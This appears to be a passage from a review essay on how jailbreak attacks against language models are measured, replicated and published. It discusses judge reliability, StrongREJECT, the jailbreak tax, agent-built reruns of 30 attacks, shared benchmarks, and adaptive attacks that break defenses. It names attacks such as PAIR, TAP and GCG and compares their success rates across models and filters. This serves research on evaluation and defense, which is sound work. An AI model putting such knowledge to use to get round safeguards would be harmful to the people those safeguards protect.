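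Using newer judges or combining several does not reliably improve scoring either. *JailMeter* (2026) applied StrongREJECT's scoring method with a series of LLMs, and with the newest, GPT-5.1, the method identified none of the real successes. This weakens the case for the common practice of validating scoring instructions once and then reusing them with whichever LLM is current. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated scores with people's ratings of how harmful responses were and found no consistent relationship, even after averaging the scores of several judges.

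### StrongREJECT and the quality of answers

A judge that perfectly separated answers from refusals would still miss how useful the answers were. In 2024, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to measure this directly. They had attempted to repeat a translation attack with a reported ASR of 43% against GPT-4, and the model's answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, uses an LLM to decide whether a response is a refusal and to rate how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

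score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so every refusal scores 0. If an answer is rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness, those ratings are converted to 0.75 and 1, which gives a score of 0.875. An answer with the lowest rating on both scores 0, the same as a refusal.

Souly and colleagues hired five people to label 1,361 responses and took the median label for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the keyword rule scored responses 0.48 higher than these labels on average, and StrongREJECT scored them 0.01 higher. Most earlier judges also overestimated success, though one commercial moderation tool underestimated it.

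They suspected that jailbreaks were making models less capable. This is hard to test on an ordinary model, because a poor answer could also mean that the model was partly unwilling to help. So they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained to remove its safety behavior. Dolphin was already willing to answer, so any differences between jailbreaks had to come from the quality of its answers. They also tested GPT-4o on harmless multiple-choice questions with the same jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that did most to stop ordinary models from refusing tended to produce worse answers. Researchers who select attacks by how rarely models refuse may therefore favor attacks that damage the answers.

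StrongREJECT measures answer quality more than severity. A false answer can score well because it can be both specific and convincing. The scale also doesn't distinguish a good insult from good instructions for violence. Souly and colleagues deliberately chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour. This made the benchmark safe to publish and easy to grade, but left out the information that would worry people most.

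### How much capability survives a jailbreak

*The Jailbreak Tax* gets around the problem of false answers, since its maths and biology questions have known answers. Its researchers compared each jailbroken model's accuracy with that of the original model. The "tax" is the share of accuracy lost, counting only the responses where the jailbreak got an answer:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

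For example, Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. PAIR reduced that accuracy by about 91%, so the jailbroken model solved only about 8% of the problems it answered. Another attack, which fills the prompt with example conversations, had little effect on accuracy. Across the eight attacks tested, the researchers found no clear relationship between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy. PAIR and a similar attack got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time on maths questions reworded to sound dangerous, but jailbreaks reduced the model's accuracy on those questions by up to 26%.

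How dangerous PAIR appears depends on the measure. Souly and colleagues call it one of the most serious threats because its answers scored well on StrongREJECT, but in *The Jailbreak Tax* it caused some of the largest drops in accuracy. The tasks differ, and one wrong step ruins a maths answer but may not ruin a piece of disinformation. The maths test seems closer to a dangerous technical procedure.

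The loss of capability may matter less for newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models using harmless biology questions. On average across the jailbreaks and tests, the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while the strongest, Opus 4.6, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. One reason for the difference is that 19 of the jailbreaks disguise requests with ciphers, which stronger models are better at decoding.

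*The Jailbreak Tax* found no such benefit from capability when it compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The newer study covers stronger models and a different mix of attacks. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker might. Their result is probably the better guide to current models, but it comes from one company's models and from multiple-choice questions. Losses were larger on questions that required more reasoning. The average loss was 40% in a preliminary test where the model had to act as an agent, so attackers may still get worse results on long tasks.

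If this pattern holds, the severity of an attack will depend less on the jailbreak and more on what the model can do. Poor answers from a jailbroken 2023 model would then be weak evidence that a much stronger model would also answer poorly when jailbroken.

### What subject experts can add

A correct answer is dangerous only if it helps someone do something they could not easily do otherwise. Researchers call this extra help "uplift". To measure it, they could give one group a jailbroken model and another only a search engine, and ask both to complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. If 30% of the first group and 28% of the second succeed, the uplift is small, even if the ASR is high. *The Jailbreak Tax* notes that studies often leave this comparison unclear.

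*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tests how well models resist jailbreaks, had subject experts rate the harmful requests. The experts agreed less about requests on chemistry and explosives, because a technical question with no stated purpose can have a legitimate use. The evaluation also checked whether the models' answers were relevant and practical enough to act on, but it did not directly assess their accuracy or uplift. Expert approval of the requests makes a high ASR more worrying, because the questions are at least the right ones, but it doesn't show that the answers would work.

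An attack could therefore succeed at one stage and fail at the next. The invented figures below show how the ranking of two attacks can change from stage to stage.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that get an answer (ASR) | 90% | 40% |
| Answers that are correct and complete | 10% | 80% |
| Requests that get a correct and complete answer | 9% | 32% |

A reviewer who sees only the first row would prefer attack A, even though attack B gives an attacker more than three times as many good answers. Even the last row doesn't measure harm, because B's good answers might all be available in a library.

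### Why researchers keep reporting a single number

Xu and colleagues compared 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys of jailbreaks in their S&P paper. They report that 20 of these assessed attacks by attack success rate alone, although their comparison table appears to show 18. The sample doesn't include ordinary attack papers, so it can't show how many of those use other measures. But benchmarks influence what later authors report, and none of the 28 measured whether an attack works consistently when repeated.

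Xu and colleagues' own results show that ASR can hide large differences in token use and consistency. On Llama-3-8B, one attack succeeded 97% of the time but used an average of about 444,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process) per request, while another succeeded 57.5% of the time with about 900. The attack with the highest average ASR across ten models was also the least consistent in repeated tests. Their broader framework covers success, stability, transfer to other models, resource use and "depth of disruption", but it doesn't measure the severity of real-world harm. "Depth of disruption" refers to changes in a model's internal states.

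Attack success rate (ASR) may be popular because it lets reviewers easily see whether a new attack beats the old ones. Severity studies are harder to compare because each may use its own scale, experts and tasks. A machine-learning reviewer may also be unable to tell whether the chemistry in a model's answers is right. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference from how reviewing works, and researchers have not tested it by comparing reviewers' scores.

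Severity studies are also much more expensive. Souly and colleagues could run and score a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 of their requests for less than $1. Their human labels cost $2,500, or about $1.84 per response, and the labelers did not need to be specialists. Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment covered eight attacks, three models and 50 requests, so having an expert assess one response for each combination would take 1,200 assessments. At 15 minutes per response and $100 an hour, that would cost $30,000. Adding a second expert to check whether the first was reliable would double the cost.

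Researchers also need to know what the model could have done without its safeguards. *The Jailbreak Tax* establishes this baseline by adding refusals to models that would normally answer, and suggests that developers give researchers access to versions without safety training. Developers already have such versions, and Zhu and colleagues used one for their agent test. Developers can also rate severity in-house and test whether an attack gets past their filters, while most outside researchers can do neither for a closed model.

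Severity ratings are also hard to publish in a form that readers can check. Ideally, a paper would include the request, the answer and the expert's explanation of why the answer would work. For a truly dangerous answer, that would mean publishing the instructions along with an expert's confirmation that they would work. If researchers withhold the instructions, reviewers and readers have to take the most important evidence on trust. Testing harmless stand-ins avoids this problem but requires assuming that the model would lose about as much capability on dangerous tasks as on the harmless ones, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge they do.

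### The case for keeping ASR

ASR still has advantages. A student can use it every day while developing an attack or defense, and it works for any request that a judge can read. Beyer and colleagues criticize current practice at length, but they also give the case for small test sets. Some automated attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries per request, so larger test sets would exclude researchers with less computing power. Small test sets are also enough when the effect is large. If a safeguard cuts the ASR from 90% to 5% with the same judge, requests and number of attempts, a sampling error of several percentage points hardly matters.

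They also note that machine learning has advanced with flawed measures before. Image generation improved rapidly even though people criticized its standard scores for bias and for disagreeing with human perception. But Beyer and colleagues attribute the lack of progress in research on attacks against image classifiers partly to faulty evaluations that hid which defenses worked. Jailbreak research seems closer to the image classifier case, because a weak defense may look strong until somebody attacks it properly, while anyone can see that a generated image has improved.

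Zhu and colleagues' findings give another reason to keep ASR. If strong models lose little capability when jailbroken, getting past the safeguards is most of what an attacker needs. For a fixed set of serious requests, a carefully measured ASR would then indicate severity better than it did in 2023. Readers would still need to consider it alongside evidence of what the model can do without safeguards.

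Several improvements would take little extra work. Researchers could plot success against the number of attempts, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, and give unmodified requests the same number of attempts. They could check about 100 responses by hand, which Beyer and colleagues consider manageable, and report how often the judge was wrong. They could also run the attack on harmless questions with known answers to see how much of the model's capability remains. Full uplift studies could then focus on the few attacks that work on current systems without making the model's answers much worse.

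## Who checks published attacks, and where can the checks appear?

Readers of a jailbreak paper have to rely on the authors' own measurements until somebody else checks them. Suppose a paper reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 80% for a new attack and 50% for an older one, and concludes that the new attack is stronger. There are at least three ways to check this:

- A rerun repeats the paper's own experiment, with the same model, requests, judge and settings, to see whether the new attack still reaches about 80%.
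- A common test runs both attacks, and perhaps many others, on the same models with the same requests and judge.
- A critique asks whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. If the new attack had 100 attempts at each request and the old one had a single attempt, both figures could be correct and the conclusion still wrong.

Researchers have recently published several large replications and shared benchmarks of jailbreaks. There are fewer places to publish critiques, and some researchers want conferences to create a track for critiques.

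### Thirty attacks rebuilt by AI agents

In 2026 Fang and colleagues used AI agents to rerun 30 attacks from 26 papers. In their system, Jailbreak Foundry, one agent reads a paper and plans the work, another writes the code, and a third compares the code with the plan and asks for corrections. The process took an average of 28 minutes per attack. The agents could consult the original code for 22 of the attacks and rebuilt the other 8 from the papers' text alone.

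For each attack, Fang and colleagues picked one main result from the original paper, usually the one for the newest GPT model, and matched the original conditions as closely as they could. The deviation is the rebuilt attack's ASR minus the ASR in the original paper. For example, PAIR's reported ASR against GPT-4 was 62% and the rebuilt version's was 64%, so the deviation was +2 points.

Across the 30 attacks, the mean deviation was +0.26 points, but this average hides larger differences because attacks that scored above their published figures offset those that scored below. Ignoring direction, the mean deviation was 5.7 points, and deviations ranged from −16 to +20. (Three of the listed deviations do not match the ASRs printed beside them. Recalculating from the ASRs gives the same +0.26, but 5.9 instead of 5.7.) Eighteen attacks came within 5 points of the published figure, and six differed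 from it by more than 10.

One step in the procedure also pushed the mean upward. When a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short, another agent looked for the cause and tried to fix it, and the system kept the new version only if its ASR was at least as high. Attacks that scored too high had no such step, so four that overshot by 13.5 to 20 points stayed as they were. The repair step ran on six attacks and raised their mean deviation from −16.2 to −7.6 points. This raised the mean across all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points, so it would have been around −1.5 without the repairs.

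A rerun that scores 20 points above the published result is as far off as one that scores 20 points below it. The largest overshoot was an attack that scored 88% in the rerun, up from 68% in the paper. Fang and colleagues attribute this partly to their version retrying more reliably, which may make it a better attack but also means it is not quite the published one.

A mean of −1.5 would still be small, and the results are fairly reassuring, since the reruns roughly reproduced most of the ASRs these papers reported. But the papers are not a representative sample. Fang and colleagues considered only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, and all but one of the reruns targeted a GPT model. Their system also can't handle white-box attacks yet, so the 30 do not include GCG.

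A matching ASR doesn't prove that the agents rebuilt the same attack, either. In their conference slides, Fang and colleagues describe closer checks on a few attacks, including a manual audit of four, which all passed with scores from 12 to 16 out of 16. They call these checks "not an exhaustive trace proof" for all 30 attacks.

### What a matching success rate leaves open

Using the paper's own judge is the right choice for a rerun, but the rerun then repeats the judge's mistakes. If the judge counts useless answers as successes, a faithful copy of the attack will produce the same useless answers and get the same inflated ASR. Because judges disagree so much about what counts as a success, a deviation of zero between the original and rerun ASR shows that the result is repeatable but is only weak evidence that it is correct.

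In three cases, Fang and colleagues substituted GPT-4o for the human judges used in the original work. The deviations were −6.0, +2.0 and −4.2 points. This is mildly encouraging for GPT-4o as a substitute, but two judges can reach similar totals while disagreeing about which responses succeeded. Checking for such disagreement would require giving both judges the same responses.

Attack papers usually also claim that the new attack beats earlier ones, and rerunning only the new attack doesn't test that comparison. For example, the lopsided comparison of Generation Exploitation with GCG could be reproduced exactly, and the problem would show only if someone gave both attacks the same number of attempts or questioned the conclusion.

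### When authors do not share their code

Fang and colleagues also tested how much the original code matters. They rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the code as well. The mean attack success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the original papers reported 77.0%. The code added about 5 points for one attack and nearly 49 for another. Papers often leave out default settings, the exact format of prompts, and what the program does after a failed attempt.

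The main results fit this pattern. The eight attacks that the agents rebuilt from text alone fell short of the published ASR by an average of 4.5 points, while the other 22 exceeded it by an average of 2.0. The comparison is rough, because the eight include all three attacks with substitute judges. But it suggests that researchers who have worked only from the text should be careful about announcing a failed replication. A missing detail could easily account for a shortfall of 10 points, or in a bad case 50.

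Code is often missing. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, looked for official code from 382 papers on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination, all from the two years after ChatGPT's release. They found it for 44% of the papers. The share was 87% for benchmark papers. Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run the benchmark code, with a limit of four hours for setup and debugging. Only 39% of the 31 benchmarks had code that ran without modification.

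Several benchmarks failed because they relied on OpenAI's Python library without specifying a version, and a major update stopped their code from working. Each later user then has to find a fix, and Chu and colleagues point out that different fixes can lead to different results. Researchers cited benchmarks more if the code worked immediately, but the general quality of the code made no clear difference. Prominent authors also received more citations, though their code was not noticeably better.

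Shared toolkits reduce this problem by giving researchers one tested version of each attack. Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues (2025) released *AdversariaLLM*, a toolkit with twelve attacks, after finding existing code "fragmented and oftentimes buggy". A mistake in a shared version affects every paper that uses it, but it is easier to notice and fix than a different mistake in each of thirty repositories.

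### Testing attacks under common conditions

Three recent projects tested many attacks side by side.

| | Jailbreak Foundry | JailbreakRadar | MLCommons v1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 30 | 17 | 12 (11 analyzed) |
| Models | 10 | 9 | 8, all with downloadable weights |
| Harmful requests | From AdvBench | 160 | 264 |
| Judge | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Several LLMs, calibrated against human labels |
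| Can outsiders see which attacks it used? | Yes | Yes | No |

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) complained in *JailbreakRadar* that researchers had mostly tested attacks alone or compared them with only a few others, under conditions that did not always match. They limited attacks that repeatedly rewrite a prompt to 50 changes per request. They judged one response to each prompt, except for Generation Exploitation, which got 50. Common conditions are hard to define when attacks work so differently.

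Chu and colleagues also sent the models the original requests without any attack. Llama 3 answered 39% of them. PAIR's ASR on the same model was 46%, only 7 points higher. At least eight of the 17 attacks scored below 39%, so on that model an attacker would have done better without them. Readers couldn't make these comparisons if a paper reported only the ASR with the attack. The baseline may be high partly because of the requests, which are the same 160 that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized for including harmless ones.

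The results changed again when Chu and colleagues tested the attacks against eight defenses. The simple adaptive attack that ICLR accepted in 2025 had an average success rate of 87% across the models, but a single input filter cut that to zero. PAIR and a related method, TAP, started with lower success rates but still exceeded 15% with all eight defenses running. The team concluded that attacks that start from a fixed template deserve lower priority, and hoped the results would help researchers "avoid incremental work".

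Jailbreak Foundry's common test covers newer models, and the results depend heavily on which attack is paired with which model. GPT-5.1 had an average ASR of 29.5% across the 30 attacks, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, averaged only 9%, yet one attack succeeded 82% of the time. A paper that tests its attack on two or three models could therefore make the attack look strong or weak, depending on which models it uses.

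These tests are expensive without automation. In *Bag of Tricks*, Xu et al. ran seven attacks against six defenses under varied settings, which took about 354 experiments and 55,000 GPU hours. Few academic groups could afford to repeat that for every new attack.

### A benchmark with a private attack set

MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, took a different approach to openness in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) selected known attacks from papers, practitioners and community submissions. They sent each model a set of harmful requests, first directly and then with the attacks applied. On average, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that they call the resilience gap.

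They do not publish the prompts, the code, or even the names of the attacks, partly to prevent misuse. They are also concerned that developers could train their models on a public test, which would raise scores without making the models more robust in general. Both concerns seem reasonable, and the second applies to AdvBench and most of the test sets researchers use to compare attacks.

But secrecy makes the result harder to check. An average rise of 7.57 points is small compared with the ASRs in most attack papers. The models may have been unusually robust, the attacks weak, or the implementations poor, and an outsider can't tell which. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including real robustness, a failure to understand the altered prompts, errors by the judge, and refusals triggered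 by anything that looks like a jailbreak. They also report that the judge's error rate was above their target, partly because it classed too many safe responses as unsafe.

Maple and colleagues keep the full records and let authorized auditors and trusted researchers examine them under controlled conditions. So far this has included a review of the attack code by a member organization of the consortium. An outside review would be more convincing. Because the attacks are unnamed, the benchmark can be used to test models but not to confirm or correct any particular paper. JailbreakRadar and Jailbreak Foundry are more useful for checking a published ASR.

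### Models that change or disappear

Rerunning an attack exactly requires the original model, but developers of closed models update them, add filters around them, and eventually retire them. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), an early version of JailbreakRadar, noted that an update can disable an attack. It appeared as a preprint in February 2024, and ACL published the final version in July 2025, so some of the models had changed or aged before the check was published.

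TAP shows how quickly an accurate result can lose its relevance. The paper reported an ASR of 94% against GPT-4o. In a common test of ten models, Fang and colleagues measured 86% against GPT-4o and 0% against GPT-5.1. Anyone who checked the original claim only on GPT-5.1 might have concluded that it was false. GPT-5.1, the newest model in the test, was released in November 2025, so even the 0% result is already about a year behind the best current systems.

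Suppose a 2024 paper reports an 80% attack success rate against a closed model that its developer has since retired. A replicator tries the attack on the successor and gets 20%. The original figure may have been too high, the developer may have improved the safeguards, or the replicator's code may be wrong. If the paper also reported 60% on a model with downloadable weights, the replicator can repeat that experiment exactly. A result near 60% would suggest that the code works and that the drop to 20% came mostly from changing models. A result of 25% would point to a problem with either the replicator's code or the original paper. Neither result would show whether the 80% was right, because nobody can run the retired model.

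This is a good reason for authors to include at least one downloadable model in every attack paper, even if readers care more about the closed ones. Authors can also keep the closed model's responses so that other researchers can at least check the scoring years later with a better judge. For harmful responses, this may require controlled access of the kind MLCommons offers.

The model used as the judge can also become unavailable. Most of the papers that Fang and colleagues reran had used a GPT model as the judge. When the developer retires that model, later researchers have to use another one, and a change in the ASR could come from either the judge or the attack. Saved responses with human labels would let them measure how much the old and new judges differ.

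Conferences have mostly accepted these limits. NeurIPS does not require authors to release code, and its checklist, which is included in papers such as *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025), recognizes that access to closed models may be limited. NeurIPS still asks that other researchers have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". If the model has been retired, there may be no such path, however careful the authors were. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues studied the same problem in software engineering research in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), and called for stricter evaluation of shared code and data and more robust study designs.

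### Checks that main conferences accept

Conferences sometimes feature work on old attacks, such as Jailbreak Foundry. ICML selected it for an oral presentation in July 2026, one of 168 at the conference by the count in papers.cool's *ICML.2026* (2026). Its session, ICML's *Oral 3F AI Safety & Jailbreaks*, also included a paper that introduced a new kind of attack on image-editing models. ACL accepted JailbreakRadar for its main conference.

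Neither paper is a plain replication, though. JailbreakRadar also introduced a new classification of attacks and a new set of requests, and Fang and colleagues presented a new system whose output included 30 reruns. ICML seems very unlikely to accept a paper that reports only that PAIR came within 2 points of its original result, even though that is useful to know. Researchers can apparently publish checks at the main conferences if they do many at once and also build something reusable. This favors teams with a lot of time or computing power, and makes it hard for a student who has carefully repeated one experiment to publish there.

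AI agents could make published attacks quicker to check. If an agent can rerun an attack in half an hour, the effort involved no longer explains why nobody has checked the paper. A conference could run such checks on submissions, although reviewers would need to treat a lower success rate than reported as a reason to ask questions, since much can depend on details the paper leaves out. Fang and colleagues already invite authors to add attacks to a public leaderboard, which tests them all under the same conditions. Adding an entry takes less time than writing a paper, but it probably helps a researcher's career less.

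### The reproducibility track at NeurIPS

Smaller replications have a new option at NeurIPS, where the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) became an official track in 2026. MLRC began in 2018, when Joelle Pineau invited researchers to reproduce papers submitted to ICLR. It became popular with students, and some university courses built their curriculum around it. MLRC published its early reports in ReScience, a journal for replications, and moved to TMLR in 2023.

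NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* justifies such a track on the grounds that reproducibility studies are "not easily rewarded by the ML community's standard metric of novelty", since they propose no new architecture and beat no record. It explicitly welcomes confirmations, partial replications and failures. A paper showing that an attack works as reported would therefore clearly fit this track, but it would be an awkward fit for the main track, even with the main track's new contribution types.

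NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires TMLR to accept a paper, with at most minor revisions, before it can enter the track. For the 2026 track, TMLR had to reach that decision by 30 September. A committee then checks that the paper suits the track and decides whether it will be presented as a talk or a poster. The paper appears in TMLR, not in the NeurIPS proceedings.

NeurIPS justifies putting TMLR first by saying that authors can improve their papers there in response to feedback. This seems sensible for replications, where a reviewer's request for one more experiment can matter more than a deadline. But a replication then has to satisfy TMLR's reviewers before it can benefit from the track.

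The restriction on which papers count may matter more for jailbreak research. Submissions should examine work published at top machine-learning conferences and journals from 2025 onward. FlipAttack, published at ICML in 2025, would qualify, but GCG, the attack researchers rely on most, would not because it dates from 2023. The wording also seems to exclude attacks published only at security venues or as preprints. A researcher could still send a replication of GCG to TMLR itself, and perhaps present it through the separate Journal Track at NeurIPS.

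NeurIPS was due to notify authors on 7 October 2026, and the conference opens in Sydney on 6 December. No list of accepted papers seems to be public yet, so it is unclear whether any of them are about jailbreaks.

Counting TMLR's Reproducibility Certifications, a label that the track looks for, would overstate how many replications TMLR publishes, so the label is not a reliable substitute for that list. In June 2026 TMLR (2026) gave one to *Towards Representation Backdoor on CLIP via Concept Confusion*, which sounds more like an attack paper than a replication. A week earlier, it certified a survey of datasets and benchmarks for robotics.

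### The proposal for a Refutations and Critiques track

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track that covers more than reproducibility, because a reproducible result can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Their main example comes from research on training new models on the output of earlier ones. Several papers predicted that models would rapidly get worse. This prediction followed from experiments that discarded all the original human data at each step. When other researchers kept that data and added the synthetic data to it, the models got little or no worse.

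Under the proposal, reviewers would ask whether a critique is rigorous, constructive, and aimed at a central claim of the original paper. They would also consider how influential that paper is. Its authors would have a chance to respond, and the conference would link the critique and the original to each other. Schaeffer and colleagues note that conferences currently have no editorial board that can attach a correction to a paper or force authors to withdraw it.

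Much of their evidence consists of cases in which a critique ended up somewhere obscure:

- One researcher found that the authors of a new training method had compared it with a badly tuned rival. The researcher thought that nobody would value a paper about this and explained it only on Twitter.
- Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents, has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but readers have to piece this together from scattered comments online.
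- A critique of a famous paper on adversarial examples came out in Distill, an online journal, and received 2% as many citations as the original.
- A researcher named Kirsch chose TMLR for a critical paper because the journal invites reproducibility studies, and still had to argue hard against indifferent reviewers.

The new NeurIPS track could run into the same problem as the last case, because it depends on the same reviewers. The citation figure is weaker evidence, since most papers on any subject receive far fewer citations than a famous one.

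Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience, because little systematic research exists. They do not know how many critiques conferences receive or what share they reject. People who think the current system is good enough can point to a 2021 paper that won an award at NeurIPS. It re-examined more than 16 prominent publications on deep reinforcement learning and found that many supposed improvements were not real. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that critiques often have a harder time in review, and that this one came only after the field had lost years to progress that was illusory.

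They also warn that a special track might attract petty or hostile submissions, or help rival groups campaign against each other. A critique can also be mistaken. Critics of one published defense for image classifiers claimed it was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise the claim. Schaeffer and colleagues would rely on strict reviewing and replies from the original authors to limit these risks. Replies would help, but a conference schedule leaves little time for several rounds of argument, and the few people who know a subject well enough to judge a dispute often have ties to one side.

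The emphasis on influence would favor critiques of widely used jailbreak attacks, judges or test sets over critiques of minor attack variants, which would change few people's minds about anything important. That may be a reasonable use of reviewers' time, but it would leave most of the attack literature unchecked by this route. A successful replication wouldn't fit well either, since it refutes nothing.

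The two tracks could therefore complement each other, with MLRC taking confirmations and failed reruns, and a critiques track taking papers that identify unfair comparisons and unsupported conclusions. NeurIPS made a similar change in 2021, when it created a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, partly because it received too few papers on them and ordinary review criteria suited them badly. The danger is that reviewers in the main track start to treat critical work as the other track's responsibility. If they did, critiques would be easier to publish but less likely to appear beside the papers they criticize.

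## Are papers that break published defenses rewarded?

Some papers that break published defenses have won major awards. But the best-known examples come from research on image classifiers, and most of those papers tested several defenses at once. A researcher who breaks a single little-known defense may have trouble publishing the result.

### Why a defense needs an adaptive attack

Suppose a company trains a filter on 1,000 known jailbreaks, and the filter then blocks 99% of another set collected from the same websites. The company has learned that its filter recognizes familiar attacks, but little about how it would handle someone who knows the filter is there, tries inputs that look different, and builds on whichever ones get through. To measure that risk, a researcher has to attack the filter in the same way, which is called an adaptive attack.

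Attack papers and defense papers also make different kinds of claim. An attack paper needs only one attack that works. A defense paper claims that every attack in some set A will usually fail, where A might be everything that a person with black-box access could send. The figure that matters for the defense is therefore its worst case:

worst-case ASR = the highest ASR of any attack in A

Nobody can try every attack in A, so the highest ASR in a test is a lower limit on the worst case. If 19 attacks succeed 2% of the time and a twentieth succeeds 96% of the time, the worst case is at least 96%, even though the average is 6.7%. A test can therefore show that a defense is weak but can't prove that it is strong. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, conclude that researchers can do no more than try as hard as possible to break a defense and fail.

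Results from weak and strong tests aren't comparable either. Carlini's *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) gives the example of a defense that is 90% effective against a fixed set of attacks and another that is 10% effective against adaptive attacks. It would be wrong to call the first 80 percentage points better, but Carlini describes this as the most common comparison in the literature.

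Authors have a reason not to test their own defenses too hard. Two teams might independently build the same safeguard. One tests it on old jailbreaks and reports an attack success rate of 2%. The other spends three more months attacking it and gets 60%. A reviewer who compares only these figures will prefer the first paper, and the second team may decide that it has nothing worth submitting.

### Broken defenses for image classifiers

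Most of the history of breaking published defenses concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs, often images, with small changes that cause a model to misclassify them. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) examined defensive distillation, a defense that trains a second network on the output probabilities of the first. It had reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner designed stronger attacks and found that the defense gave little real protection.

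The first conference to review the paper rejected it. Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, recalls planning to send it to a workshop because the attack was so simple, then submitting it to the European counterpart of IEEE S&P when the workshop moved its deadline. One early reviewer wrote only a single sentence, which said to resubmit to a machine-learning venue. The final reviewers complained of "no real insights" and "limited novelty".

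The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy itself then accepted "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" and gave it the 2017 Distinguished Student Paper Award. By 2022, according to Carlini, it was the sixth most cited paper from any computer security conference, ahead of the paper that introduced return-oriented programming. Carlini considers that paper about 100 times more important.

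In 2017 Carlini and Wagner also bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, in a paper published at the AISec workshop. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018. Many attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, which indicates which small changes to an image would push the model toward a mistake. Seven of the nine defenses relied on making the gradient useless or misleading, so standard attacks failed, but other search methods could still find the mistakes. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, and their paper won one of the two Best Paper Awards at ICML (2018).

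*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) tested 13 more defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. All 13 failed, even though the papers proposing them had reported tests against adaptive attacks. Passing such a test is good evidence of robustness only if the attack was strong.

| Paper | Defenses tested | Result | Where it appeared | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, on distillation | 1 | Broken | IEEE S&P 2017 | Distinguished Student Paper |
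| Carlini and Wagner, on detectors | 10 | All bypassed | AISec workshop 2017 | None known |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | 6 broken, 1 partly broken | ICML 2018 | Best Paper |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | All broken | NeurIPS 2020 | None known |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 | None held | Preprint, 2025 | None known |

These awards are good evidence against the claim that leading venues ignore this kind of work. However, both prize-winning papers offered something new that other researchers could use. Carlini and Wagner introduced new attacks. Athalye and colleagues explained why several defenses had only seemed to work, and developed a technique for each of the three types of misleading gradient they found. The 2020 paper relied more on known techniques and apparently won no prize, since the awards on Carlini's website include best papers at S&P, USENIX Security and ICML, but none at NeurIPS.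 Three papers are too few to show that novelty explains the awards.

Carlini is also an author on every paper in the table. Perhaps few other people do this work, or others do it and get less attention. Either way, the awards are weak evidence of how a venue would treat a similar paper by an unknown student.

### The reviews of the 2020 paper

NeurIPS published three reviews of Tramèr and colleagues' paper, which show that reviewers can raise the question of novelty even when they accept a paper's findings. One reviewer, a security specialist, thought the paper was important because it exposed the low quality of the defense papers that conferences were accepting, but wanted the authors to state much more precisely what each attacker knew and could do.

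Another reviewer objected that earlier papers had shown such defenses fail. The reviewer wrote that "the technical part is not novel" because existing techniques had broken most of the 13 defenses, and suggested dropping some defenses from the main text and focusing on cases with a new idea or a methodological improvement.

Presenting only four interesting failures might have made the paper easier to follow, since much of the detail was in the supplement. But it would also have weakened the evidence, because readers might have wondered how many other defenses had survived. The failure of all 13 defenses suggests a general problem with how researchers were testing them, and the dull cases support that conclusion as much as the clever ones.

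The remaining reviewer asked whether the authors could turn their findings into a few automated attacks. The reviewer reasonably worried that researchers proposing new defenses might otherwise neglect strong attacks, deliberately or not. Tramèr and colleagues argued that no single automated strategy was enough and that researchers had to adapt the attack to each defense. After the rebuttal, both of these reviewers wrote that the authors had answered most of their questions about related work or automated attacks.

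### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr and colleagues brought this kind of testing to language models in October 2025. They argue that evaluation had become worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier. Researchers were testing defenses on fixed collections of old attacks, or running general-purpose attacks such as GCG without adapting them to each defense.

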